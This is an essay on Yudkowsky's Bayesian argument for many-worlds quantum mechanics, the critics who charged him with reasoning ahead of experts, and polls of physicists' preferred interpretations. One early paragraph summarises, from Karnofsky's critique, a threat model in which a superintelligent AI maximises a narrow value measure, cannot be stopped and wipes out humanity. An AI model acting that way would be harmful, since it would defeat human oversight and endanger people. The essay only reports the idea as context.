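# Reasoning Ahead of Expert Consensus: Rationalist Defenses and Revisions

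## What is reasoning ahead of expert consensus, and why was quantum mechanics the example?

Reasoning ahead of expert consensus means reaching a firm conclusion on a question before experts have agreed on an answer, or against the answer that most of them give. In the spring of 2008, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a careful reasoner can sometimes settle a scientific question with probability theory and the existing evidence while scientists remain undecided. He took his example from quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and particles, where physicists have long disagreed about what happens when somebody takes a measurement.

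Yudkowsky is self-taught. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* notes that he never attended college. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. In 2006 he began writing essays on reasoning for Overcoming Bias, then a group blog and now the economist Robin Hanson's personal blog. In 2009 he spun off a forum called LessWrong, as Asterisk's *Rat Traps* recounts. His essays from 2006 to 2009, known to readers as the Sequences, are the LessWrong community's founding texts. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015) estimates their length at between 500,000 and a million words. The part on physics began on 9 April 2008, and Yudkowsky titled his guide to it *The Quantum Physics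 Sequence*.

The Institute's main concern was artificial intelligence. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarised its case as he understood it in a critique of May 2012. There was some chance that within 20 to 100 years someone would build a machine vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. The machine would probably act to maximise some measure of value, and people would be unable to stop it. Unless its builders took great care, that measure would leave out most of what humans want, and the machine would in effect wipe humanity out. Nobody could check this by experiment, since no such machine existed.

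### The critics' charge

Critics complained that Yudkowsky and the Institute held far-reaching conclusions with great confidence on the basis of argument alone, though not all of them meant quite the same thing.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was on friendly terms with the Institute, wrote in October 2010 about a claim he called the "Scary Idea". It held that anyone who succeeds in building advanced general AI is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. In the copy of his article on the site of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics and had "not yet seen a clear logical argument" for the claim.

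In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science*, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2010) criticised the quantum essays themselves. He said he favoured neither side of the physics dispute because, as far as he could tell, both fit the data equally well. He held that science seeks empirical confirmation or disconfirmation, whereas simplicity and beauty are extra-empirical criteria that are hard to justify philosophically and have often enough favoured the wrong hypothesis in the history of physics. On his view, an argument from simplicity therefore could not settle the dispute even if it were convincing.

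Karnofsky worried about what people might do with an untested theory. He imagined the Institute switching on an AI that it believed to be safe, after 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the formal proof of its safety. He still put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90 percent, and he called the launch "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory". In another part of the critique, which a LessWrong user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, he wrote that the Institute's staff and supporters seemed to him to believe in their own superior rationality without good evidence. He thought the Sequences did not provide that evidence, just as enjoyable essays on what makes a good basketball player would not show that their writer could play.

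Five years after Pigliucci, the blogger Topher Hallquist accused the LessWrong community of being "against scientific rationality". Alexander, who quotes the article at length to rebut it, reports Hallquist's view that even top experts are fallible and that the remedy is to have other experts check their work. Alexander thinks most of the article is unfair, but he concedes that the complaint about quantum mechanics is potentially the strongest of its four against Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's support for his preferred interpretation is, he grants, remarkably strong on a subject where some of the world's best minds disagree.

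The quantum essays drew this attention because Yudkowsky used them to defend, as a general practice, the kind of reasoning his critics distrusted on AI. His defence draws on a theorem about evidence and a measure of simplicity.

### Bayes's rule and the cost of a longer hypothesis

Bayes's rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

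The prior odds compare the probabilities of two hypotheses before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. Yudkowsky (2016) gives a medical example in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*. There is one sick patient for every four healthy ones, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4. A test comes back positive for 90 percent of the sick and 30 percent of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 3:1. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 3:4, so a patient who tests positive has a 3/7, or about 43 percent, chance of being sick.

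Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends this form because it makes the strength of evidence easier to grasp. The usual unit is the bit. Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* describes one bit as a factor of two. In the medical case, the prior odds of 1:4 are −2 bits and the positive test adds about 1.6, for a total of about −0.4, or slightly worse than even odds. Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1:1, whose logarithm is zero, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

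The rule takes the prior odds as given, and Yudkowsky gets them from description length. The description length of a hypothesis is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that generates its predictions. A hypothesis of length L gets a prior weight of 2^(−L), so each additional bit halves the weight. Computer scientists call this length Kolmogorov complexity, and the scheme for learning that starts from these weights is Solomonoff induction.

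Shorter hypotheses should get more probability because the total cannot exceed one. Yudkowsky compares probability to a lump of clay, since putting more on one possibility means taking some off the others. There are unlimited possible programs, and the number of bit strings doubles with every bit of length, so the shares must eventually shrink towards zero, and longer programs must on average get less. Coin tosses give an intuition for the exact rate. The chance that a series of fair tosses spells out one particular program of L bits is 2^(−L), because each bit could have come out differently and so each extra bit halves the chance.

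Lengths also depend on the programming language, as one reader pointed out in the comments under the original blog version of *The Dilemma*, the essay in which Yudkowsky applied the measure to physics. Translating between languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which matters little when two hypotheses differ greatly in length but may matter a good deal when they differ by only a few bits.

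Now take two hypotheses, Short and Long, which assign the same probability to every result that anyone can observe. The shortest program for Long needs 20 more bits than the shortest program for Short. The prior odds are then 2^20 to 1 in favour of Short, or 1,048,576 to 1. An experiment comes in. Both hypotheses gave its result the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1:1 and the odds remain 1,048,576 to 1. After a thousand such experiments the calculation is

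1,048,576 × 1^1000 = 1,048,576

and the odds have not moved. Long has by then passed a thousand tests without a failure, but so has Short. Things would go very differently if the two ever disagreed about what to expect. Thirteen independent results, each three times as probable under Long as under Short, would be enough to overturn the prior, because 3^13 is about 1.6 million. A million to one is a heavy handicap for a theory that has no predictions of its own, and a fairly light one for a theory that has.

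### One measurement, with and without collapse

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by assigning a number, called an amplitude, to each arrangement it could be in. When several arrangements have nonzero amplitudes, the system is in a superposition of them. This differs from ordinary ignorance about which arrangement is real, because amplitudes can cancel. If a beam of light can reach a detector by two routes, an experimenter can arrange half-silvered mirrors so that the amplitudes for the two routes cancel and no light arrives, even though light arrives when one route is blocked.

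Yudkowsky's guide to the series contains a simple example of a measurement. A particle is in a superposition of being to the left and to the right of some dividing line. A sensor detects which side it is on and shows LEFT or RIGHT, and a person reads the display. The ordinary law by which quantum states change over time treats each part of a superposition separately and adds up the results. If the particle is on the left, the sensor ends up showing LEFT; if it is on the right, the sensor ends up showing RIGHT. For a particle in a superposition of both, the law therefore gives:

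```
(particle left, sensor shows LEFT, person sees "LEFT")
  +
(particle right, sensor shows RIGHT, person sees "RIGHT")
```

The sensor is now part of the superposition, and so is the person, who is also made of particles. Yet people looking at a sensor have only ever seen one of the two words, never a blend.

The older response is to add a second law, which says that when someone makes a measurement, every part of the superposition vanishes except the one that person sees. Physicists call this collapse. It is part of the Copenhagen interpretation, which grew out of the work of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg in the 1920s. Pigliucci wrote that this interpretation was apparently still the majority position among quantum physicists in 2010.

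Hugh Everett proposed the alternative, the many-worlds interpretation, in 1957. It has no second law, so both lines of the result above remain real. One contains a person who sees "LEFT" and the other a person who sees "RIGHT". Neither notices anything odd, because each sees a single definite word. The two parts can no longer cancel or otherwise affect each other in practice, because the sensor, the person and the surrounding air now differ between them. This separation is called decoherence, and "world" is a loose word for one of the separated parts. Yudkowsky often calls the view "macroscopic decoherence", which stresses that it applies the ordinary law to large objects and adds nothing.

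Suppose the amplitudes are 0.6 for left and 0.8 for right, and a laboratory repeats the measurement a thousand times. Physicists on both sides will expect about 360 readings of LEFT and 640 of RIGHT, since both use the Born rule, which squares the amplitudes to get probabilities (whether many-worlds can justify the rule is in dispute). The results therefore won't show which side is right. Some rival theories treat collapse as a physical process with testable effects, but Yudkowsky's argument is about the textbook version, where the two accounts are related much as Short and Long are.

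### The argument of "The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?"

Yudkowsky published *The Dilemma* on 13 May 2008, about a month into the series. Several readers, including the AI researcher Shane Legg, had asked why he was writing so much about physics. He answered partly that physics allows absolutely clear-cut cases. In healthcare or economics, people may be unable to show formally which hypothesis is simplest or what the evidence supports. With many-worlds and collapse, he maintained, one could write both hypotheses as programs and "count the lines of code", and nobody disputes the evidence. He does not carry out the count in the essay. Quantum mechanics gave him an example in which scientific custom and the probability calculation lead to different beliefs without any dispute over the data.

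Yudkowsky begins with the custom that a scientist who proposes a new theory must derive from it a new prediction that distinguishes it from the old theory. Someone then tests the prediction. If it comes true, scientists accept the theory, and if it fails, the theory's champion recants in public. Yudkowsky knows that working scientists fall short of this, and he capitalizes "Science" to show that he means the ideal.

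Many-worlds was proposed in the 1950s with no such prediction. It fits the same experiments as the existing theory, and it adds a great many worlds that nobody can see. A scientist who follows the custom will say that one can do without the extra worlds and should, at least until somebody finds a test. So the physicists who don't accept many-worlds are not being careless or stubborn. Yudkowsky insists on this because he thinks they applied the method correctly and it gave them the wrong answer, which means the fault is in the method rather than in how they used it.

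The probability calculation favors the opposite conclusion, he argues, because the simplest equations that cover the known evidence contain no special exception for human-sized objects, and collapse is such an exception. It would also be the only law in physics that is non-linear and acts faster than light, and its supporters have never specified it exactly, since they leave open what counts as a measurement. If the two theories were written as programs, both would include the ordinary law, and one would also need code for collapse.

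Description length measures the length of a program, regardless of how much output it produces. A program that prints all the whole numbers is far shorter than one that prints a single number made of a thousand random digits. Many-worlds is therefore not penalized for its countless worlds, although many people's first reaction is that they make the theory extravagant. A comment under the essay, evidently by Legg, identifies this as the essay's central point. It says that people who reject many-worlds may well accept Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, but that they judge simplicity by intuition and would reach a different verdict if they used the shortest effective description. The commenter added that the connection to AI safety was not yet obvious to him. Pigliucci's reconstruction of the argument misses the distinction between intuitive simplicity and description length,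 since it groups simplicity with beauty as a non-empirical ground for preferring a theory, while Yudkowsky means a length that one could in principle count.

Elsewhere in the series, he uses a spaceship to make the unseen worlds seem less strange. The ship travels so far that, because the universe is expanding, no signal from it can ever reach Earth again. Should people on Earth believe that it stops existing at that moment? Someone who believes in collapse similarly believes that parts of a quantum state stop existing once they are out of reach.

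Scientific custom also gives weight to the order of discovery, which plays no part in Bayes's rule. Under this custom, a successful prediction supports only the theory whose author first made it. Collapse was proposed before many-worlds, by what Yudkowsky calls sheer historical contingency. In another essay in the series, he imagines a history in which physicists thought of many-worlds first, and he expects that they would have dismissed a later proposal of collapse as the work of a crackpot.

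Others had made the simplicity argument before Yudkowsky. According to Aaronson in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, supporters of many-worlds such as the physicist David Deutsch often compare it to Copernican astronomy, as an enlarged picture of the universe that follows from Occam's razor and some observed facts. Yudkowsky adds a conclusion about scientific method.

Yudkowsky doesn't think that teaching young scientists about Solomonoff induction, and changing nothing else, would avoid that conclusion, because the demand for new predictions guards against a real danger. Centuries ago, he writes, people widely believed that the wise could work out the secrets of the universe by thought, and that going out to look was an inferior method. Science began as a rebellion against them. Its founders held that people who sit in armchairs trying to be wise drift off into fantasy, so they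 accepted only experiment as the test of a theory. If a theory may now replace a successful predecessor because it seems more reasonable and elegant, someone else could put angels into physics on the same grounds. Knowing probability theory is no protection either. Yudkowsky's example is Robert Aumann, a Nobel laureate who proved a famous theorem about Bayesian reasoners and was also a believing Orthodox Jew. Aumann helped with a project to test the Torah for hidden prophecies and concluded that it had failed to confirm them. Yudkowsky asks whether it would help such a man to think that he could now forget about the experimental method.

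He gives a fuller account in the next day's essay, *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality*. If the early scientists had only replaced Aristotle's armchair reasoning with their own, he writes, their movement would soon have died out. They chose to trust nobody, including themselves, and built an institution that works with people as they are. Under its rules, a scientist who is irrationally attached to a pet theory can win only by making a successful new prediction that others can replicate, which means running a test that the theory could fail. Stubborn individuals can therefore produce knowledge that is more reliable than they are. He grants that letting a probability calculation override the result is "not a trivial step". When LessWrong later reran the essay, a reader asked how anyone could make sure that the calculation was not just more armchair reasoning.

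*The Dilemma* leaves the reader with two options. The first is to believe in countless unseen worlds even though no experiment has favored that theory over the old one, which breaks the rule that has kept angels out of physics. The second is to keep the rule and accept, against the probability calculation, that most of the quantum state disappears whenever people can no longer see it. Yudkowsky rejected the second option as "embracing insanity" and warned readers that he would rebut clever attempts to escape the choice in later essays.

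### Inside view and outside view

Two terms from forecasting research help describe the disagreement between Yudkowsky and his critics. An inside view is a judgment reached by working through the particular mechanism or argument at hand. An outside view is a judgment based on how similar cases have usually turned out, or how often similar reasoners have been right. A couple planning a new kitchen take the inside view when they estimate the time for each job and get a total of six weeks. They take the outside view when they ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took and learn that none took less than ten weeks.

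*The Dilemma* argues entirely from the inside view, comparing two theories by a measure of simplicity and drawing its conclusion from the result. Karnofsky's objection to launching a supposedly safe AI rests largely on the outside view. Without identifying an error in the proof, he observes that complex plans usually fail when the planners get no feedback along the way, and he expects this one to fail too. He applies the same kind of test to people when he asks what the Institute's staff have achieved that would show unusual rationality.

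*The Dilemma* opens with a comment from one of Yudkowsky's readers, who used the name Recovering irrationalist. After following the quantum essays, the commenter found many-worlds overwhelmingly likely. The commenter could see no flaw in the explanation and still thought Yudkowsky was right. But understanding what plenty of brilliant quantum physicists had not seemed almost too good to be true, and the commenter was "suspicious of myself for believing the first believable explanation I met".

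An outside view depends on which cases one counts as similar, and here the choice is not obvious. If Yudkowsky belongs with the self-taught amateurs who claim that physicists have made an elementary mistake, he seems unlikely to be right. But Deutsch, an Oxford physicist, holds the same view with at least as much confidence, and has likened his colleagues' reluctance to accept it to Galileo refusing to believe that the Earth goes round the sun. Alexander, who says he knows nothing about quantum mechanics, mentions both comparisons without settling the question, and suggests that a professor may be entitled to more confidence than an amateur.

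## Was the quantum material meant to teach a method or to settle the physics?

A common defense of Yudkowsky is that he was using many-worlds as a worked example to teach a way to weigh theories, so criticizing him as an amateur at physics misses the point. On this view, a reader could doubt the physics and still accept the method.

Yudkowsky's account of his aims gives this some support. In *The Dilemma* he said that he wanted a clear-cut case and had other reasons too. He returned to the question three weeks later, on 4 June 2008, in the essay "Why Quantum?". The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Why Quantum?*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, describes many morals best illustrated by quantum mechanics "and its misinterpretation".

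Some of those morals do not require many-worlds. Yudkowsky's guide, *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, includes an argument about personal identity that does not depend on whether collapse happens. Experiments can show that swapping two photons leaves exactly the same physical situation, so it makes no sense to ask which photon is which. Yudkowsky concludes that a person's survival from one day to the next cannot consist in keeping the same atoms.

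One defender on LessWrong also offered a modest version of the main conclusion. In this reading, Yudkowsky was claiming that many-worlds explains quantum phenomena more simply than collapse does and is therefore more probable from the outset, not that it is true.

But Yudkowsky went further, writing in the guide that many-worlds "wins outright given the current state of evidence" and that the argument should have ended fifty years earlier. On 12 June 2008 he published several shorter reading lists drawn from the series. One covers only the science, for students whose textbooks have confused them. Another, *And the Winner is… Many-Worlds!*, makes the case for many-worlds, which he calls "Not just plausible, not just strong, but overwhelming." He allowed that new evidence could displace the theory, but saw no particular reason to expect any.

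A theory can be simpler than its rival without being overwhelmingly more probable. If collapse added only one bit to the description of the physics, many-worlds would be just twice as probable. Yudkowsky doesn't count the bits, so his readers have to judge how much simpler many-worlds is from his description of how odd a law collapse would be.

Part of what he taught about method also depends on his verdict about the physics. In the part of the guide on rationality and science, he takes it as settled that collapse theories are silly, and asks how early physicists went wrong and why their successors haven't all changed their minds. If the early physicists did not go wrong, he has no error to explain with his better method. So he meant both to teach a method and to settle the physics.

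How much a reader loses by doubting that verdict depends on which claim the reader took from the essays. They support at least three:

- Simplicity should affect what people believe when the data are silent.
- Physicists neglect this, which is why so many of them resist many-worlds.
- A reader whom Yudkowsky has persuaded about quantum mechanics should give more credit to his other unpopular claims.

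### Attempts to replace the example

Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong commenter who had studied the physics, disputed Yudkowsky's verdict from the beginning. In *Why Many-Worlds Is Not The Rationally Favored Interpretation* he responded to an essay on "privileging the hypothesis", the mistake of singling out one possibility for attention without evidence that justifies doing so. Yudkowsky had illustrated the mistake with a murder case, quantum mechanics and religion. Porter pointed out that the site was about rationality, and that readers could understand the fallacy without the quantum example.

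Porter later asked the community to repair the Sequences in the same way. He did not accept many-worlds, but he objected much more strongly to the claim that it was *obviously* correct. He argued that Yudkowsky had reduced the debate to Everett against collapse and left out serious rivals. His main example was the physicist John Cramer's transactional interpretation, which has a single world and allows causation to run backward in time as well as forward. Porter thought the flaw was easy to see but shallow. Rewriting the whole series seemed hopeless to him, so he suggested that a working group identify each argument that relied on the verdict for many-worlds and find a substitute.

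One reader offered money towards a rewrite anyway. Another thought that fixing the physics would not address the problem. This reader said the series was supposed to contrast reasoning with reliance on experiment, but Yudkowsky had spent at least two-thirds of the text on quantum mechanics and had started an unnecessary dispute over it. The reader thought the series was a failure just because it was still unclear whether he had won, since the dispute was meant to be a case study and had become the main thing people argued about.

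The same reader cited another of Yudkowsky's principles against him, that beliefs should "pay rent" by telling people what experiences to expect. The reader asked why anyone should have an opinion about whether many-worlds or collapse is more probable if both lead to identical expectations. Another commenter answered that someone who accepts many-worlds does expect that no experiment will ever support a collapse theory. The commenter added that anyone who is indifferent between theories that experience can't separate should also be indifferent to solipsism, the view that nothing exists beyond one's own experience.

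I find the point about solipsism the stronger of the two. The prediction about experiments only helps against versions of collapse that experiments could detect, and data could provide evidence for or against those versions.

Someone else suggested using Ptolemy against Copernicus instead, an example schoolchildren already learn. Ptolemy put the Earth at the center of the heavens and Copernicus put the Sun there. One commenter thought that Copernicus had made better predictions by introducing oval orbits, but others replied that the ovals were Kepler's. Copernicus kept circles, with smaller circles riding on them as in Ptolemy's system, and a naked-eye observer would have found the two systems about equally accurate over a few decades. They are therefore a fair example of rival theories that fit the same data, though the smaller circles make Copernicus's advantage in simplicity less obvious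 than many people remember.

One commenter's reply to the proposal suggests why it would not have satisfied Yudkowsky. The commenter thought the subtext of the quantum essays was that even professional physicists don't get it. The old dispute can't show living experts making a mistake, because no astronomer today defends Ptolemy. An author who wants to show that has to choose a dispute that is still open, but an open dispute has no agreed answer, so he can't demonstrate to a doubtful reader that the experts are the ones who are mistaken.

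A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Why Quantum?* doubted that the experts had made the mistake. Some physicists are trying to describe collapse exactly by adding a random term to the Schrödinger equation, the ordinary law of quantum change. The commenter asked why anyone should take these efforts less seriously than many-worlds. If they deserve serious consideration, a physicist who hasn't yet chosen may be waiting for a better-specified rival to many-worlds rather than misunderstanding simplicity.

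Another LessWrong reader drew a harsher conclusion than Porter's. Yudkowsky had claimed to have a better method than the usual scientific one, and he had chosen quantum mechanics to demonstrate it. If the demonstration failed, perhaps the method was weaker than he claimed or he lacked the technical knowledge to use it there. Both possibilities bear on whether an outsider who knows Bayes's rule can apply it to a specialist subject and get a reliable answer, though neither casts doubt on the rule itself, which is a theorem.

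Yudkowsky planned from the start to turn the quantum series into one or more e-books, and by October 2012 LessWrong users were discussing changes to an official e-book of the Sequences. The Institute published the collection in 2015 as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The editors left out much of the technical physics but kept a section on many-worlds, followed by the essays on science and probability. The later text of *The Dilemma* has the same opening exchange with readers and only small changes of wording, such as "writing" about quantum physics where the blog version has "posting". In *The fourth book of rationality* (2018), a blogger summarizing that part of the collection presents the quantum controversy as a place to test the method. The shorter selection emphasizes the lesson more, but it still presents the physics as a case that Yudkowsky has won.

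### Hallquist's charges and Alexander's reply

Porter wanted to keep the lesson despite the problems with the example, but Topher Hallquist objected to the lesson itself. In *LessWrong against scientific rationality*, published on 30 July 2015, he wrote that attacking mainstream scientific rationality "was always the entire point" of the Sequences. Scott Alexander answered his charges one by one five days later in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*.

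Hallquist accepted that many-worlds is a reasonable position and that a dedicated amateur can sometimes hold strong opinions where experts disagree. He complained that Yudkowsky had not sent his readers to physicists who defend other views. Alexander found that Yudkowsky had done something close to this. Yudkowsky warned at the start of the series that he was giving his own view and that others existed. In a comment he told readers to check a textbook or Richard Feynman's book *QED*, and to ask a physicist they trusted whether he had got it right. He added that he was mostly relying on the fact that neither the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, nor Hanson, nor several thousand other readers had told him the physics was wrong. That is a sensible check on whether he explained the theory correctly, but a weaker one on his verdict on many-worlds, because Porter had repeatedly objected to the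 verdict without needing to find a mistake in the basic physics.

The charge about philosophy concerned Yudkowsky's impatience with philosophers for still debating whether there could be "zombies", beings physically identical to people but without consciousness. Hallquist replied that progress is often slow because the questions are hard. Alexander answered that Hallquist himself had written that he saw through a famous argument for God's existence at about twelve, and that Aquinas's arguments, which convinced most of the brightest people in the West for five hundred years, "suck". Alexander thinks everyone, himself included, dismisses philosophical arguments this way, and that it is unfair to condemn only Yudkowsky for it.

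Hallquist also said Yudkowsky was sure that cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. Alexander found a comment in which Yudkowsky broke the question into parts. Yudkowsky gave the core technology an 80 to 90 percent chance of working, declined to estimate the chance that the companies would stay solvent, and said the weakest link was whether humanity would survive long enough. Alexander tried 90, 75 and 10 percent for the three parts, which multiply to about 7 percent. That is far from certainty, although Alexander still considers Yudkowsky overconfident about the technology.

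The last charge was about diet. Yudkowsky had claimed that dietary scientists who ignored their own evidence had killed millions, and had linked to the journalist Gary Taubes. Alexander, a psychiatrist, thinks Taubes's main theory of obesity is wrong and Yudkowsky's reading of him unsophisticated. But he argues that Hallquist misunderstood the theory and mocked several claims that leading nutrition researchers by then accepted. For example, a scientific committee had just dropped the long-standing advice to limit total fat.

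These replies clear Yudkowsky of some particular accusations, but Hallquist's general objection is harder to answer. He argued that even if an ideal reasoner would not need the rules of science, human beings are not ideal reasoners and so have no reason to give up the rules. He compared this to abolishing the police because Superman would not need them. Most people rely on a peaceful society for safety rather than on skill at fighting, and in his view science may likewise be the only way for ordinary people to make progress on very hard questions. If he is right, finding flaws in experts is of limited use to most people, because they have no better method.

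Alexander replies that thinking clearly may be a skill people can learn, like rocket science, and that universities hardly teach it. He does not want it to replace knowledge of a subject. He describes people with doctorates and medical degrees who gave a beautiful analysis of a complicated process in cell chemistry, then used it to argue that vaccines cause autism. They had the specialist knowledge but lacked something else. He also asked two senior psychiatrists the same questions about treatment and got opposite answers, each confident that the research supported him. The patients could not wait fifty years for more studies. By then Alexander was expected to be an expert himself, so advice to follow the experts gave him no way to choose.

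He accepts the label "against scientific rationality" only in the sense that he wants science to go further. He is thinking of essays such as "Science Isn't Strict Enough", in which Yudkowsky argues that scientific custom lets people believe any silly idea that experiments haven't refuted, while probability theory allows exactly one degree of belief for a given set of evidence.

This describes half of Yudkowsky's proposal well. He does want to be stricter with physicists who keep collapse because nobody has disproved it. But he also wants to loosen the rules by letting a reader accept many-worlds without the new prediction that scientists customarily require. Hallquist worried about the looser half, because a person who skips the test also loses its protection against bad reasoning. LessWrong's wiki entry *Criticisms of the rationalist movement* states that Alexander has "refuted" the complaint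 that the movement puts inductive reasoning above empiricism. Alexander shows that Hallquist was unfair on several points, but he offers no evidence that people who study the Sequences become reliable enough to do without the test.

### Parapsychology as a substitute

Alexander tells readers that perhaps they shouldn't trust the quantum series to make the point, and offers parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, instead. After fifty years of experiments, about half of which found positive results, researchers produced an unusually well-conducted meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. It supported psychic powers with p < 1.2 × 10^−10. If there were no such powers and the experiments were sound, results at least that strong would turn up less than about once in eight billion tries.

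By the usual standards that is superb evidence. Alexander still does not believe in psychic powers, because a theory that includes them would have an enormous description length. If we generously treat the result as a likelihood ratio of eight billion to one, or about 2^33, it is worth 33 bits. If the program for a world with psychic powers needs 60 more bits than the program for a world without them, the final odds are still 2^27 to 1 against, or about 134 million to one. (The 60 is invented for illustration, since nobody has written either program.) Faulty experiments are also a more ordinary explanation, since they can produce a strong pooled result without any new physics.

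The example supports the claim about simplicity fairly well. If a prior can outweigh a strong experimental result, it can surely decide between two theories when the results favor neither. Someone who shares Pigliucci's distrust of simplicity could reply that scientists may reject psychic powers because of evidence, since such powers conflict with a great deal of well-tested physics and biology. In the quantum case, there is no such body of evidence to decide between the theories.

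Alexander's parapsychology example does much less to support the claim that scientists neglect simplicity. Most scientists reject psychic powers despite the published statistics, and Alexander says that everyone already prefers the probability calculation to the formal rules in the right circumstances. The remaining task is to state the practice exactly, so that people don't also dismiss surprising results that are true. He respects Yudkowsky's choice of a different example, since readers might have concluded from this one that only parapsychology had a problem. But the parapsychology example adds no new criticism of physicists, and their supposed error was the reason for wanting a live controversy.

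Parapsychology also teaches people to hold back when an experiment points to something strange, whereas many-worlds was meant to teach them to accept a strange conclusion without an experiment that points to it. Yudkowsky gives another example of that second lesson later in the same series, in "Einstein's Speed", where he describes how Einstein claimed to know that his theory was right before the public proof came in. In this case there is an agreed answer, and Einstein had it early. The example shows that getting ahead of the evidence is possible, but it can't show how often people who feel equally sure turn out to be right, because Einstein is famous for having been right. It is also limited because Einstein was a physicist working on physics.

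### Does being right about many-worlds earn trust elsewhere?

In "Why Quantum?" Yudkowsky wrote that the balance of arguments was overwhelmingly tipped, and that physicists who denied this were making specific errors in probability theory, which he had laid out for the reader. One commenter took him to mean that people he had persuaded about many-worlds and personal identity should now take his word on other contrarian claims, even without equally detailed arguments. The commenter asked, "But what if we expect adverse selection here?"

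Adverse selection is a term from insurance. The people most eager to buy a policy are often those most likely to claim on it, so an insurer that treats its customers as average will lose money. The worry here is that an author chooses which of his beliefs to defend at length. Suppose he holds ten unpopular beliefs, six of them true, and writes up the two with the best arguments, both of which are true. A careful reader checks them, finds no mistake and concludes that the author is nearly always right. But only four of the other eight beliefs are true, so trusting him on those is no better than tossing a coin.

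Yudkowsky generalized the inference in a December 2009 essay, "The Correct Contrarian Cluster". He suggested that people who get one contrarian question right are more likely to be right on others, so one could use a few clear cases, including many-worlds, to find the contrarians worth listening to. The idea is reasonable where the answers are known, as when a teacher uses a test to find the good students. But if the right answer about many-worlds is still in dispute, the test picks out people who agree with Yudkowsky, and it is no surprise if they also agree with him on other subjects.

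Another exchange under "Why Quantum?" bears on how much success in one subject should count in another. A commenter calculated that if each of Yudkowsky's hundreds of posts had even a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong about its basic point, at least one of them probably was. A second commenter objected that the errors were not independent, because the posts all came from one person's habits of thought. If those habits were bad, readers would see many mistakes rather than one. The contrarian test needs the same assumption, since a record in physics is informative about AI only if the same habits affect both. But on that assumption, if Yudkowsky was overconfident about many-worlds because he had considered too few rival interpretations, a reader should look for the same fault in his other arguments.

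He had also given his readers a reason to withhold this kind of trust. In "No Safe Defense, Not Even Science", he wrote that he was trying to break their trust in science because people cannot think and trust at the same time. One LessWrong reader wondered whether the quantum series was a test in which Yudkowsky had presented an open question as settled to see who would notice.

Alexander's review of Taubes is one example of checking a contrarian's record claim by claim. He judged about half of the claims wrong, a quarter right but already well known, and a quarter right and not well enough known at the time. He considered this "not a bad record for a contrarian". He learned a good deal from Taubes, but he had the medical training to reject the wrong half.

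## Do physicists' opinions and the simplicity argument support many-worlds?

Another defense of Yudkowsky accepts that he meant to settle the physics but argues that many physicists also believe in many-worlds. If so, he was taking a side in a professional dispute, which is much less presumptuous than overruling a profession. This defense depends on how many physicists hold that view. It also depends on whether the argument from simplicity survives specialists' objections, since an outsider can share a conclusion with experts and still hold it for bad reasons or with too much confidence.

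### What the polls found

In August 1997 the cosmologist Max Tegmark asked 48 people at a quantum mechanics workshop in Maryland for their favorite interpretation. Copenhagen came first with 27 percent and many-worlds second with 17 percent, or about eight people. Tegmark thought this was a striking change from when Copenhagen dominated, but he also admitted that the poll was "highly informal and unscientific" (quoted in Schlosshauer, Kofler and Zeilinger, *A Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics*, 2013). Several people had voted more than once, and many had abstained.

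Schlosshauer and colleagues ran their own poll in July 2011, at a conference in Austria that Zeilinger had organized. Their questionnaire had 16 questions and allowed more than one answer to each. They got 33 copies back, mostly from physicists. Copenhagen received 42 percent and many-worlds 18 percent. Nobody chose the pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them.

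Two years later, at a conference in Germany, 63 percent of 76 participants chose that same pilot-wave theory and only 4 percent chose Copenhagen. Jedlička, Kos and colleagues (2025), who collect the earlier polls in *Has Anything Changed?*, report the pollsters' explanation that the organizers had mostly invited people with similar views. The results of conference polls can evidently vary widely depending on who is invited.

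Sivasundaram and Nielsen (2016), in *Surveying the Attitudes of Physicists Concerning Foundational Issues of Quantum Mechanics*, tried to reach ordinary physicists instead. They e-mailed 1,234 people at eight universities, from graduate students to retired professors, and about 12 percent replied. They asked, "What is your favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics?" Of the 149 whose answers they could use, 39 percent chose Copenhagen, 36 percent had no favorite and 6 percent chose many-worlds. This sample was hardly neutral either, since about 44 percent of the respondents were Danish and the University of Copenhagen was one of the eight universities.

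In 2025, the journal Nature ran the largest poll so far. Gibney (2025), in *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?*, reports that Nature sent the questionnaire to over 15,000 people who had recently published papers on quantum mechanics and to people attending a meeting for the theory's centenary. It received 1,101 replies (roughly 7 percent). Asked which interpretation "provides the best interpretation of quantum phenomena and interactions", 36 percent of respondents chose Copenhagen, 17 percent chose approaches that treat the quantum state as information rather than as a physical thing, and 15 percent chose many-worlds.

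Nature later corrected its description of that last figure. The questionnaire had listed many-worlds and "consistent histories", a different interpretation without branching worlds, as a single option, and some of the 15 percent may have meant consistent histories. Only three people wrote in that they preferred consistent histories, and none of them had ticked the combined option, so the mistake may not matter much.

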